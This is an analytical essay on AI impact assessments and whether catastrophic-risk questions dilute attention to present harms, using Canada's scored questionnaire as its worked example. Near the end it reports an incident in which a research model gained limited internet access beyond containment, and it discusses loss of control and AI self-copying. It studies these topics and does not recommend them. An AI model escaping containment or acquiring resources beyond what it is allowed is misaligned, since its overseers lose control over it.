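# Whether adding catastrophic-risk questions to AI impact assessments dilutes attention to present harms

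## What impact assessments ask, and four things "dilution" can mean

An impact assessment is a structured written study of a project's likely effects, which an organisation carries out while it can still change or stop the project. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from the International Association for Impact Assessment, which describes the subject matter as a proposal's implications "for people and their environment". An algorithmic impact assessment applies the method to an automated or AI system. The assessor usually works through a template, a fixed set of questions and scales, and some templates convert the answers into a score.

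Most of the questions concern present harms, which are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, wrongful denial of benefits and loss of privacy. Some AI safety advocates want the templates to cover catastrophic risk too, meaning the possibility of an event that kills or injures very many people or does comparable damage to society. Many scholars of AI ethics expect such questions to draw attention away from present harms, a worry commonly called dilution.

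Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, describe an accountability relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as the agency or company that runs the system, gives an account of the system's effects. The forum, such as a regulator, evaluates the account and can demand changes. The assessors who write the account may be the actor's own staff, outsiders or a mixture, and several of the templates that Stahl and colleagues reviewed include warnings about a conflict of interest when an organisation assesses itself. Watkins and colleagues add that an "impact" on a form is only a proxy for a harm. The recorded impact can come to differ from what people suffer, and recording it does not oblige anyone to fix the harm.

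### An ordinary example: sorting benefit claims

Canada's federal government requires its agencies to complete a scored questionnaire for automated decision systems. One completed form, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a model that sorts Employment Insurance claims. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. The department has had about 300,000 of these recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It can then close the claims in the "no change" group and assign officers to the others first.

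A senior economic analyst in the department filled in the form. It has 52 numbered questions on impact and another 36 on consultation and safeguards. Some are factual, such as whether the system uses personal information. Others call for judgement, such as whether the clients are particularly vulnerable, whether the effects are reversible, and how much the decision affects people's rights, equality, health and economic interests. The analyst chose "little to no impact" for all four of these. The answers came to 30 points, which put the system at level 1, the lowest of four levels.

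The level determines the department's duties. At level 1, the department must publish a general explanation of how the system reaches its common results. It doesn't need to arrange peer review or give claimants special notice, and the system may issue decisions without direct human involvement. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments must also review, approve and update their published assessments on a schedule and whenever the system changes. The assessments' readers therefore include the officials who approve the system and anyone who looks up the published form.

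The analyst did consider a worst case, in which the model wrongly places the claim of someone who was owed more money in the "no change" group. Employment and Social Development Canada's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a one-off version of the same system, put the loss in such a case at $300 (median) or $900 (average). Nothing on either form concerns mass casualties. For this system, and for many others assessed with these templates, the answer to a question about mass casualties would be a quick "no".

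### Where the AI versions came from

Stahl and colleagues trace AI impact assessments to older practices in environmental protection, human rights and privacy. Watkins and colleagues compared five older types of assessment (environmental, human rights, privacy, fiscal and data protection) and found ten components common to all of them, including a source of legitimacy (often a statute), an event that triggers the assessment, a time frame, public access and some form of redress. In Europe, the human rights influence is the most visible. Mantelero (2026) traces it from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to the EU's AI Act in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advisory note for EU-funded researchers.

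AI impact assessments have also inherited criticisms of the older practices. Watkins and colleagues cite work arguing that environmental, fiscal and privacy assessments can give only the appearance of accountability. The digital rights group Access Now similarly argues in *Why we need human rights impact assessments for AI* that without clear direction from governments, an assessment can become a box-ticking exercise.

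The review by Stahl and colleagues is the best record of what the early templates for AI impact assessments contained. The team searched four academic databases and three web search engines, wrote to 242 organisations and stopped collecting in September 2021. It found 181 documents and excluded most of them, largely because they used AI inside some other kind of assessment or discussed AI assessments without explaining how to do one. Of the 38 that remained, 16 came from academic institutions, nine from public bodies and the rest from companies, civil society and standards or professional bodies.

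Stahl and colleagues cite 21 of the 38 documents for human rights, the most frequent topic. Ethics (chiefly bias, fairness and misuse of data) and privacy were also common. They cite only seven documents for a dedicated discussion of safety, meaning harm to humans from AI systems, and three for environmental impact. Their list of issues has no category for catastrophe. Some templates may have included a question about disasters under a safety heading, but catastrophe was not a theme in any of them. Only one template distinguished short-, medium- and long-term risks.

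Newer templates look much the same in this respect. ISO/IEC's standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (first edition, 2025) opens with concerns about discriminatory outcomes, environmental harm and job losses. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" impacts, including foreseeable misuse. That phrase could include some disasters, but the assessor has to decide which. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes an AI tool that suggests risks to assessors under six headings, ranging from discrimination to malicious uses. A catastrophe would have to fit under one of these headings.

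Practice lags behind the templates. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 38 interviews with developers, users and experts in five EU countries between summer 2024 and early 2025 (*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The interviews covered systems in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. None of the developers or users assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risk, and some also looked for bias. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Some interviewees asked for templates. The AI Act will require some users of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and the European Commission is seeking comments on a draft questionnaire for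 it (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

FRA's sample is small, and many of its interviewees were still waiting for guidance on a new law. But if assessors now give most rights no structured attention, as the interviews suggest, there is less attention for catastrophic-risk questions to displace than one would expect from the templates.

### Present harms, catastrophic risk and tail risk

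"Catastrophic risk" and "tail risk" mean different things, though writers on this subject often use them interchangeably. A tail risk has a low probability and very large consequences, and is named for the thin end of a probability distribution. If a pricing model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bankrupting an insurer, that is a tail risk for the insurer, but the bankruptcy would not be a catastrophe for society. A catastrophe that experts thought likely would not be a tail risk.

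Tail risks are hard to record on a form. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as ten certain deaths, but an assessor has no past cases from which to estimate that probability. A benefits department, by contrast, can estimate its error rate by checking a sample of closed claims. Putting both estimates on the same likelihood scale hides this difference.

The boundary between present harms and catastrophic risks is also blurred. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "emerging risks" for those that arise at the frontier of AI capability. Some of these are already causing documented harm, including the use of AI in fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks. The term also covers biological weapons and loss of human control over AI, where the evidence is less certain and the damage could be far greater. A cyberattack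 can fall into either category, depending on whether it empties one bank account or shuts down a country's hospitals.

Present harms can also be very large. Access Now cites the Dutch tax authorities, whose use of an algorithm to detect benefits fraud led them to falsely accuse and penalise thousands of people, many of them from minorities or on low incomes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that large-scale discrimination could threaten society and democratic institutions on a scale comparable to the risks that regulators usually single out. On that view, some questions about discrimination are already questions about severe societal risk. The dispute over templates is clearest between opposite extremes, such as a wrongly refused benefit and an engineered pandemic.

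### Four meanings of dilution

Dilution means that adding catastrophic-risk items reduces the effort, score, legal weight or public concern that present harms receive. FRA's interviewees overlooked most rights without any sign that questions about catastrophe had distracted them, so neglect alone is not evidence of dilution. Each of the four kinds of dilution can also occur without the others, and a design that prevents one may not prevent another.

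The most intuitive kind of dilution is that of effort. An assessor has limited hours, and each new question uses some of them. The forms are already long. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines a data protection assessment with a fundamental rights one, runs to 64 pages. Two of the documents in Stahl and colleagues' review warn about excessive burden, one of them because companies might have to look for every conceivable risk. But an organisation that faces a harder form may put more people on it. The most direct test would be to give comparable assessors the same system, with the extra questions on only some of their forms, and compare how many present harms each group finds and how specifically it describes them. Records of time spent before and after a template changed would be weaker evidence, since other things change in the meantime.

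The Canadian benefits form shows why such a study needs a comparison group. The analyst pasted the same two sentences, about reducing the backlog and freeing officers' time, under six questions. One was about why the system would have little effect on people's rights and freedoms, and another was about why it would have little effect on their equality, dignity and privacy. The pasted text is irrelevant to both. The form had no catastrophic-risk items, so perfunctory answers can occur without them, though a longer form might lead to more pasting.

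Adding questions can lower a system's percentage score even if the assessor works as hard as before. Suppose a template has 100 possible points and a system scores 30, all for present harms. The template's owners then add catastrophic-risk items worth 50 points, and the system scores zero on them. It still has 30 points, but its share of the maximum drops from 30% to 20%. In Canada, duties depend on that share and the lowest level ends at 25%, so such a system could lose safeguards even though nothing about it has changed.

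The two Canadian benefits forms may show this effect. The earlier one used an older version of the questionnaire with 35 numbered impact questions. It scored 27 points, which put it at level 2 and required peer review and a plain-language notice to the public. The later one had 52 questions and scored 30 points, but that put it at level 1, which required neither. A larger maximum score would produce this result. However, the analyst also answered some of the shared questions differently, and none of the new questions concerned catastrophe, so the comparison is only suggestive. Researchers can test the effect properly without new assessments by adding the proposed items to completed forms and recomputing the levels. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method that avoids the problem. It rates each right separately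 on four levels, without numbers or averaging across rights, so a new item cannot pull down the rating for discrimination.

Lawmakers or the drafters of a code can give catastrophic risks more legal weight than present harms by making catastrophic risks compulsory to assess and leaving present harms to the assessor's discretion. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* finds this pattern in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code deals with systemic risk, which in the AI Act means a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Fundamental rights appear among the possible systemic risks but not in the code's list of "specified" ones. The relevant evidence is textual: which items are compulsory, what happens to a company that skips them, and how the wording changed between drafts. To establish dilution, the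 drafting history would also have to show that present harms lost their place because catastrophic risks gained one.

Rules on present harms can weaken for reasons unrelated to catastrophic-risk questions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in benefits and hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. According to FRA, the amendments the Commission had proposed were meant to support competitiveness. This delay is not dilution, though it may matter more to the people these systems affect than any added question.

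The last claim is that talk of catastrophe may divert attention, leaving the public less worried about discrimination or officials with less money and time to address it. A survey experiment can test the effect on public opinion by showing randomly chosen people different accounts of AI risk and then measuring their concern about present harms. It provides little evidence about officials. Budgets, staffing and agendas are better evidence there, though they are often ambiguous. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, environmental impact and copyright. Bengio and colleagues left all of these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on emerging risks, explaining that they want to complement other bodies that consider the broader concerns, including a United Nations scientific panel. Whether this is displacement or a division of labour depends on whether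 the other bodies do the work and whether governments read the results.

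## The arguments for and against adding the questions

Few of the best-known writers in this dispute discuss assessment forms. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Alex Hanna and Emily M. Bender, *Scientific American*, 2024) addresses policymakers and the public and never mentions impact assessments. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) is about AI ethics and public debate, and mentions risk assessments only in passing. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues), an essay in *Noema*, is mostly about public priorities but has one sentence on questionnaires. On the safety side, *Big bang, low bar* (2024), by the philosopher Price, criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed catastrophic AI risk, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025)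 reconstructs the claim that such risks are a distraction and finds it largely unsupported.

The literature on impact assessments has a gap on catastrophic AI risk. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021), for example, explains how organisations decide which harms to count, but it isn't about catastrophic risk. Most arguments about templates therefore apply claims about public debate to assessment forms, and some of those claims hold up better than others when applied this way.

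### Why critics expect dilution

The case against adding the questions starts from limited time. Richards and colleagues observe that governments can pass only so many laws in a year and that researchers cannot consider every risk at once. Their only example of a form is a questionnaire asking researchers how their work might further existential risk, meaning human extinction or something close to it. They argue that researchers who had to complete it might neglect more pressing questions, such as whether their work is reproducible and whether their models amplify social biases. The essay contains no data to support this prediction.

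A question about mass casualties takes almost no time to answer for a system like the Canadian benefits model, but a serious answer for a general-purpose model that can write software and discuss virology requires specialists. Environmental assessments already use specialists. Metcalf and colleagues list wildlife biologists, archaeologists, chemists and ethnographers among the contributors, and note that more varied methods let an assessment cover a wider range of impacts. If a company hires a biosecurity specialist to answer the new questions, it spends more money, but the person checking for discrimination has as much time for that work as before.

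Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that work on known harms doesn't impair work on existential risk. Limited attention doesn't explain this asymmetry, because time spent on bias also takes time away from bioweapons. Their claim also requires that work on present harms helps to prevent catastrophes. They believe it does because every path to extinction by AI passes "checkpoints", such as a fully automated economy or AI control of weapons of mass destruction, where people could notice the danger and intervene. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligent system could get past the later checkpoints by manipulating people and markets, and that experts disagree about which of the earlier ones matter. Another reply is that someone has to look for a checkpoint to notice it, and a question about control of weapons is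 one way to make an assessor look.

Another objection is that nobody can check the answers. Jecker and colleagues point out that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no equivalent of the actuarial statistics available for asteroid strikes. Without such statistics, a regulator couldn't check a claimed 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, so a company could enter almost any small number. Jecker and colleagues also warn that vivid stories of calamity can pull a risk assessment's estimates towards them.

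Christian Sandvig told a Canadian parliamentary committee that algorithmic impact assessments assume harms are foreseeable (testimony on openparliament.ca). He feared that many are not, because many scandals involved outcomes that no one would have wanted. If he is right, poor foresight affects questions about discrimination as well as questions about catastrophes.

Jecker and colleagues also offer a partial solution, hazard analysis, which defines risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. People can use it to lower a risk without knowing its probability. An assessor who can't say how likely a chemistry model is to help someone poison a city can still say whether it answers questions about nerve agents, who has access to it and whether anyone monitors its use. A regulator can verify all three. The objection is therefore strong against questions about probability but much weaker against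 questions about what a system can do and who can use it.

The critics also distrust companies' motives. In their Scientific American essay, Hanna and Bender accuse corporate AI labs of using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They call the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 "toothless". Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest whenever people who profit from AI lead the debate about its ethics. A distant risk is convenient for a company because the company doesn't have to compensate anyone or withdraw a product today.

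Writers on impact assessments raise a more specific version of this worry. *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024) notes that EU law leaves much of the work of identifying risks to technology providers, and quotes a concern that companies will concentrate on whichever risks disrupt their business least. Metcalf and colleagues add that a company that judges its own assessment may gradually come to decide for itself what the law means, a process that sociologists call legal endogeneity.

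Swoboda and colleagues doubt that AI companies warn of extinction to distract from present harms. The tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that gives such warnings invites regulation. Present harms can also be bad for business. In February 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, one of his reasons was the burden on the state's AI companies, which suggests that such rules can be costly for them.

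Both sides have interests in the debate. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A vice-president at Google co-wrote the *Noema* essay, so dismissing extinction risk does not show independence from the industry. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on both kinds of harm to work together, but they share some of the critics' suspicion. Their paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if "safety" comes to mean only future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

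A company's motive matters less to the design of a template than how much choice the template gives the company. A company that can choose which risks to assess may write ten pages about superintelligence and one about wrongful refusals. It has less room to do this if every question is compulsory and the catastrophic-risk questions require tests.

The critics' last argument is that the new questions could draw attention away from people whom AI systems have already harmed. According to Metcalf and colleagues, a harm becomes an "impact" only once the parties to an assessment agree to count it, and those who suffer most are the least likely to be counted and have the least power over the process. Watkins and colleagues call the choice of impacts an ethical one because it puts some concerns and communities ahead of others. On this view, adding a question about engineered pandemics changes the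 order of priority even if every existing question stays. The existing questions may also start to look minor. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker and colleagues imagine a reader asking, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?"

A wrongly refused claimant could plausibly receive less attention this way, but other pressures may offset the effect. Watkins and colleagues observe that assessors tend to choose impacts they can measure. For example, it is easier to estimate a new development's effect on a city's tax base than its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community. A benefits error rate is far easier to measure than the risk of a pandemic, so this tendency should lead assessors to pay more attention to wrongly refused claims than to catastrophic risks.

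### Why safety advocates think existing templates miss catastrophes

The main example in Metcalf and colleagues supports both sides. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The firm followed the United Nations guidelines and found an "actual impact" on rights including security, privacy and freedom of expression. One impact it listed was that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. By then about 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh, the UN's human rights chief strongly suspected genocide, and critics were accusing Facebook of playing a key role. The assessment didn't mention the refugee crisis. It mentioned genocide twice, once in describing steps Facebook had already taken and once in discussing how the company could help victims.

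Metcalf and colleagues use the case to show how much the impacts recorded in an assessment can differ from the harm people suffered. A safety advocate could add that an assessment designed around rights missed a catastrophe that had already happened, and that a direct question about mass violence would have been hard to leave blank. But Facebook commissioned the study and decided for itself how to respond to the findings, so stronger outside oversight might have helped as much as a direct question.

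Price makes a broader argument for the questions under the slogan "Big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals on the booster rockets, had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. After NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management told the investigating commission that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

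Price suggests comparing the risk from a technology that might threaten the whole species with the risk in commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He also argues that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be the more harmful mistake, so those who want to set it aside need the stronger case.

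Richards and colleagues liken such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every other problem. They note that societies don't reason this way about asteroids, on which they spend relatively little because a strike is unlikely. Price accepts that tiny probabilities can lead to absurd caution. He would rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and he says experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny.

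Both sides agree that the probability of a catastrophe matters, so they disagree mainly about how high it is. Price's principle sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously. That justifies asking about catastrophic risk, which takes little time for most systems, but it doesn't establish how much time assessors should spend on the answer.

Legal wording may also keep tail risks out of impact assessments. Kieslich and colleagues note that EU law covers known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and that most assessments use established measures and fail to identify new impacts. They suggest recruiting a wide range of people, including members of marginalised groups, to write short stories about how a technology might affect the future. Researchers then read the stories for impacts missing from existing lists. The method is slow, can be expensive and was not designed for catastrophes, but it shows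 that looking further ahead can bring more affected people into an assessment.

### A rare disaster on a five-by-five grid

A common way to rank risks is to rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The table shows how four invented hazards would score.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequent errors delay people's benefits | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| A chatbot often gives the wrong office hours | 5 | 1 | 5 |
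| A rare failure kills ten people | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A rare failure kills ten million people | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The delayed benefits score three times as high as either fatal failure, and the wrong office hours score the same as ten million deaths. The highest severity rating is 5, so ten deaths and ten million deaths get the same rating. The lowest likelihood rating is 1, so a 1 in 1,000 chance may get the same rating as a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Multiplying the ratings also assumes that a severity of 5 is only five times as bad as a severity of 1. Careful assessors would get the same scores, which is what advocates mean when they call such templates structurally blind to tail risk.

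On this grid, the catastrophe is the hazard at risk of neglect. Whether adding it dilutes the present harm depends on how the template combines the scores. Suppose the template originally covers only the present harm, delayed benefits, with a score of 15, and the catastrophe is then added with a score of 5. The overall result falls to 10 if the template averages the scores, but stays at 15 if it takes the highest.

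Replacing the boxes with numerical estimates would fix the ranking, but the results would depend on a guessed probability. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the smaller disaster has an expected toll of 0.001 deaths a year and the larger one 1,000, so the larger disaster would outrank almost anything else on the form. NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of 1,000 about the chance of failure of a machine they had built and flown. If the probability here were lower by the same factor, the larger disaster's expected toll would fall from 1,000 deaths a year to one.

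A scale that is too coarse hides the catastrophe, while a precise one gives great weight to a number that nobody can verify. Drafters can avoid both problems by keeping catastrophes out of the shared score. For instance, they can add a gate question, a yes-or-no item that triggers a separate assessment and adds no points. Guidance from researchers at Berkeley instead proposes keeping everything in one assessment and adding factors written for catastrophes.

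### Whether the two sets of worries compete

Some safety advocates reject the premise that attention to catastrophe has to come from somewhere else. In their view the two worries are complements, so that concern about one kind of AI harm raises concern about the other. Swoboda and colleagues test the distraction argument by splitting it into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk:

- more hype and investment
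- tech executives dominating policy debates while calling for self-regulation
- companies steering discussion towards future risks
- politicians writing laws for future systems

For each, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. On legislation, they point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement, and that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes. They also cite a 2023 analysis that found search interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations working on it, had held steady or grown.

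These trends are weaker evidence than they look, because interest in everything to do with AI rose after ChatGPT, and interest in discrimination might have risen faster without the talk of extinction. Experiments can address that problem. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce people's concern about immediate harms.

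The complements argument is more convincing about concern than about time. A person can become more worried about two things at once, but a reviewer has limited time to divide between them. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about present harms might put money into removing bias and toxic material from training data, which on some accounts of existential risk would achieve nothing. Richards and colleagues give an example of direct conflict, in which limits on the open release of models might keep a dangerous system contained but could also obstruct efforts to promote transparency and prevent monopolies. Both examples are about remedies, whereas an assessor can describe both risks on one form without choosing between them.

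Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and deny that a sharp line separates catastrophic harms from other harms. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained both. They describe many catastrophic risks as "scaled up" versions of familiar social harms. Disinformation that misleads some voters is a present harm, for example, and enough of it could permanently disable a democracy. They are writing about how to organise research, and conclude that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

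If Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, one well-written question can often cover both present harms and catastrophic risks. A question about what a model learned from its training data could reveal both slurs and weapons recipes, with little extra time needed to answer it. But opponents could use the same reasoning to argue that the new questions are unnecessary. If a catastrophe is a familiar harm on a larger scale, drafters might only need to add higher severity levels to their existing questions. That wouldn't work for every risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering, and a questionnaire about benefit decisions has no obvious place for them.

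A related argument is that AI can cause a disaster only through ordinary human failings such as carelessness, overconfidence and malice. Organisations already have reasons to reduce these, so they would have little need to study doomsday scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most. For example, several research teams could each act responsibly and still create a danger when someone combines their work. A template with good questions about data quality and staff training would reduce some catastrophic risks, but it wouldn't prompt an assessor to consider that combination.

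### What still counts as speculative

The critics rely heavily on the word "speculative", but they apply it to different things. Richards and colleagues use it for a superintelligent AI that exterminates humanity. They accept that less capable systems could contribute to millions of deaths, for instance if a military put a flawed one in charge of nuclear weapons, and they expect wide agreement that AI should stay out of the nuclear chain of command. They would presumably support a template question about that. Hanna and Bender are more dismissive. In Scientific American, they compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys, and deny that the models can reason.

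Since events in 2026, that comparison no longer holds, at least for cyberattacks. In April, citing a leap in hacking ability, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

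An assessor can now ask whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers and expect an answer based on tests. Evaluators can give the model a copy of some vulnerable software and count how often it breaks in. Anthropic's decision to hold back a product it could have sold more widely also complicates the claim that companies like to focus on severe risks because doing so costs them little, although calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. The evidence doesn't provide the probability of a cyberattack that kills thousands of people, which also depends on the attackers, the defences and how long hospitals can manage without their computers.

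The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less complete. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. These were only computer designs, and an attacker would still have to make and release the substance. An assessor can test whether a model gives dangerous advice, but measuring how much closer that advice would bring a novice to a working weapon would require a much more elaborate study.

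Evidence about loss of control also now comes partly from observation, not just thought experiments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The incident shows that containment can fail, but not that a system could resist a determined attempt to shut it down, still less survive without people to run its power plants and make its chips.

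Permanent loss of control and human extinction caused by an AI system acting on its own both remain speculative in the critics' sense. Nobody has observed either, and no test on a present-day system can measure how likely they are, so a likelihood rating for extinction would be a guess. An assessor could still determine whether a system can act for long periods without supervision, obtain money or computing power, or copy itself to other machines.

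## Canada's questionnaire and what new questions do to its score

Employment and Social Development Canada completed the federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment form for its benefits model. Since April 2020, departments have had to complete one for every new system that makes or supports decisions about individual cases. The form has no section on catastrophes, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which maintains it, publishes the maximum points for each section, so anyone can work out how a new section would change a system's score.

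### How points become duties

The Secretariat revised the form in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's May 2026 description of the tool lists 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, questions about impact up to 52, and questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision up to 62 combined. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, or what the department does to reduce the risks.

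A system's level depends on its risk points as a percentage of 169. Level 1 covers scores up to 25%, level 2 covers 26% to 50%, level 3 covers 51% to 75%, and level 4 covers anything higher. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it can deduct 15% from its risk score.

Systems at higher levels must meet stricter requirements. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) requires no peer review at level 1, at least one expert reviewer at levels 2 and 3, and at least two at level 4. Levels 3 and 4 also require contingency plans, and the required human involvement in decisions increases with the level. Some duties apply at every level, including legal advice, testing, monitoring and a way for people to challenge a decision, so a system that drops a level loses only some of its safeguards.

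Impact questions account for less than a third of the risk points. A system with the worst answer to every impact question and no points anywhere else would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is level 2. A real system with such severe effects would also get points for other things, such as using personal information, but it would need 77 more to reach level 4.

### Whether any question would catch a catastrophe

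The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the full wording of the revised form. The form's impact section has 21 numbered questions. The first eight cover how the system fits into the department's work, such as whether it makes the decision itself or advises an officer, and whether it will change staff jobs. The next two cover whether the effects of a decision are reversible and how long they could last.

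In five more questions, the assessor rates effects on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". These questions cover people's rights and freedoms; their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; their health and well-being; their economic interests; and the sustainability of an ecosystem. The last six questions are mostly about fairness, including whether the department will test the system's performance for people of different ages, races and genders, which clients stand to lose most, and what happens to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

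None of these questions mentions mass casualties. An assessor who foresaw a disaster could rate the effect on health as very high and the effects as irreversible and perpetual, but could give the same answers for a decision that might kill one person. Assessors report the proportion of clients the system covers, but not the number of people. Outside the impact section, one yes-or-no question covers whether malicious actors are especially likely to exploit the system, with fraud for financial gain as its example.

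At least one department has used the form for a system whose errors could kill many people. Kate Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024), written for the World Privacy Forum, mentions Transport Canada's assessment of a programme that checks air cargo for explosives and other threats before it leaves for Canada. The question about health could cover passengers on the aircraft, but many of the other questions concern "clients", who are presumably the people shipping the cargo.

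Earlier documents came a little closer to addressing catastrophic risk. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) quotes a completed form that asked whether the stakes of the decision were very high. The 2025 wording doesn't include that question. A draft guide, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, described level 4 as covering "serious to catastrophic harm", including harm to society and the environment. The current label is "very high impact". Both changes may have been ordinary editing.

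In 2025, the advocacy group AIGS Canada asked the Secretariat for stronger safeguards, comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for scenario planning and mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The revised questionnaire asks for neither, although the June 2025 changes strengthened testing and monitoring, which overlaps with the group's request for continuous monitoring.

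Even a well-written catastrophe question on this form would not cover many dangerous systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the requirement to systems involved in administrative decisions, meaning decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The government's 2021 text of the directive also exempted national security systems.

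### What a ten-point section would do

The figures below illustrate the effect on scores using two invented systems. They assume that neither system earns the mitigation deduction.

Suppose a system that ranks visa applications scores 88 out of 169 points, or 52%, which puts it at level 3. The Secretariat then adds a ten-point section on catastrophes, on which the system scores zero. Its score falls to 88 out of 179, or 49%, which puts it at level 2. The department no longer has to prepare a contingency plan, and officers may have a smaller part in the decisions, even though applicants face the same system as before.

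Few systems would be close enough to a threshold to drop a level. If level 3 starts at exactly 51%, only systems with 87 to 91 points would fall from level 3 to level 2. The benefits model, which scored 30 points on an older version of the form, would be at level 1 with or without the new section. The existing mitigation deduction can lower a score more. It would cut the visa system's 88 points to about 75, which is 44% of the maximum. But the department has to adopt safeguards to get that deduction, whereas the new section would lower the percentage without any improvement to the system.

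The second system helps officials decide which laboratories may work with dangerous pathogens. It uses little personal information and scores only 20 points on the ordinary questions. It gets all 10 points on the catastrophe questions, for a total of 30 out of 179, or 17%. That puts it at level 1, with the same score as the benefits model, whose worst case was a claimant losing a few hundred dollars.

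The laboratory system would therefore need no peer review. Under the Secretariat's guide, reviewers should first check the department's answers and confirm the level, but a level 1 system has no reviewer to do this.

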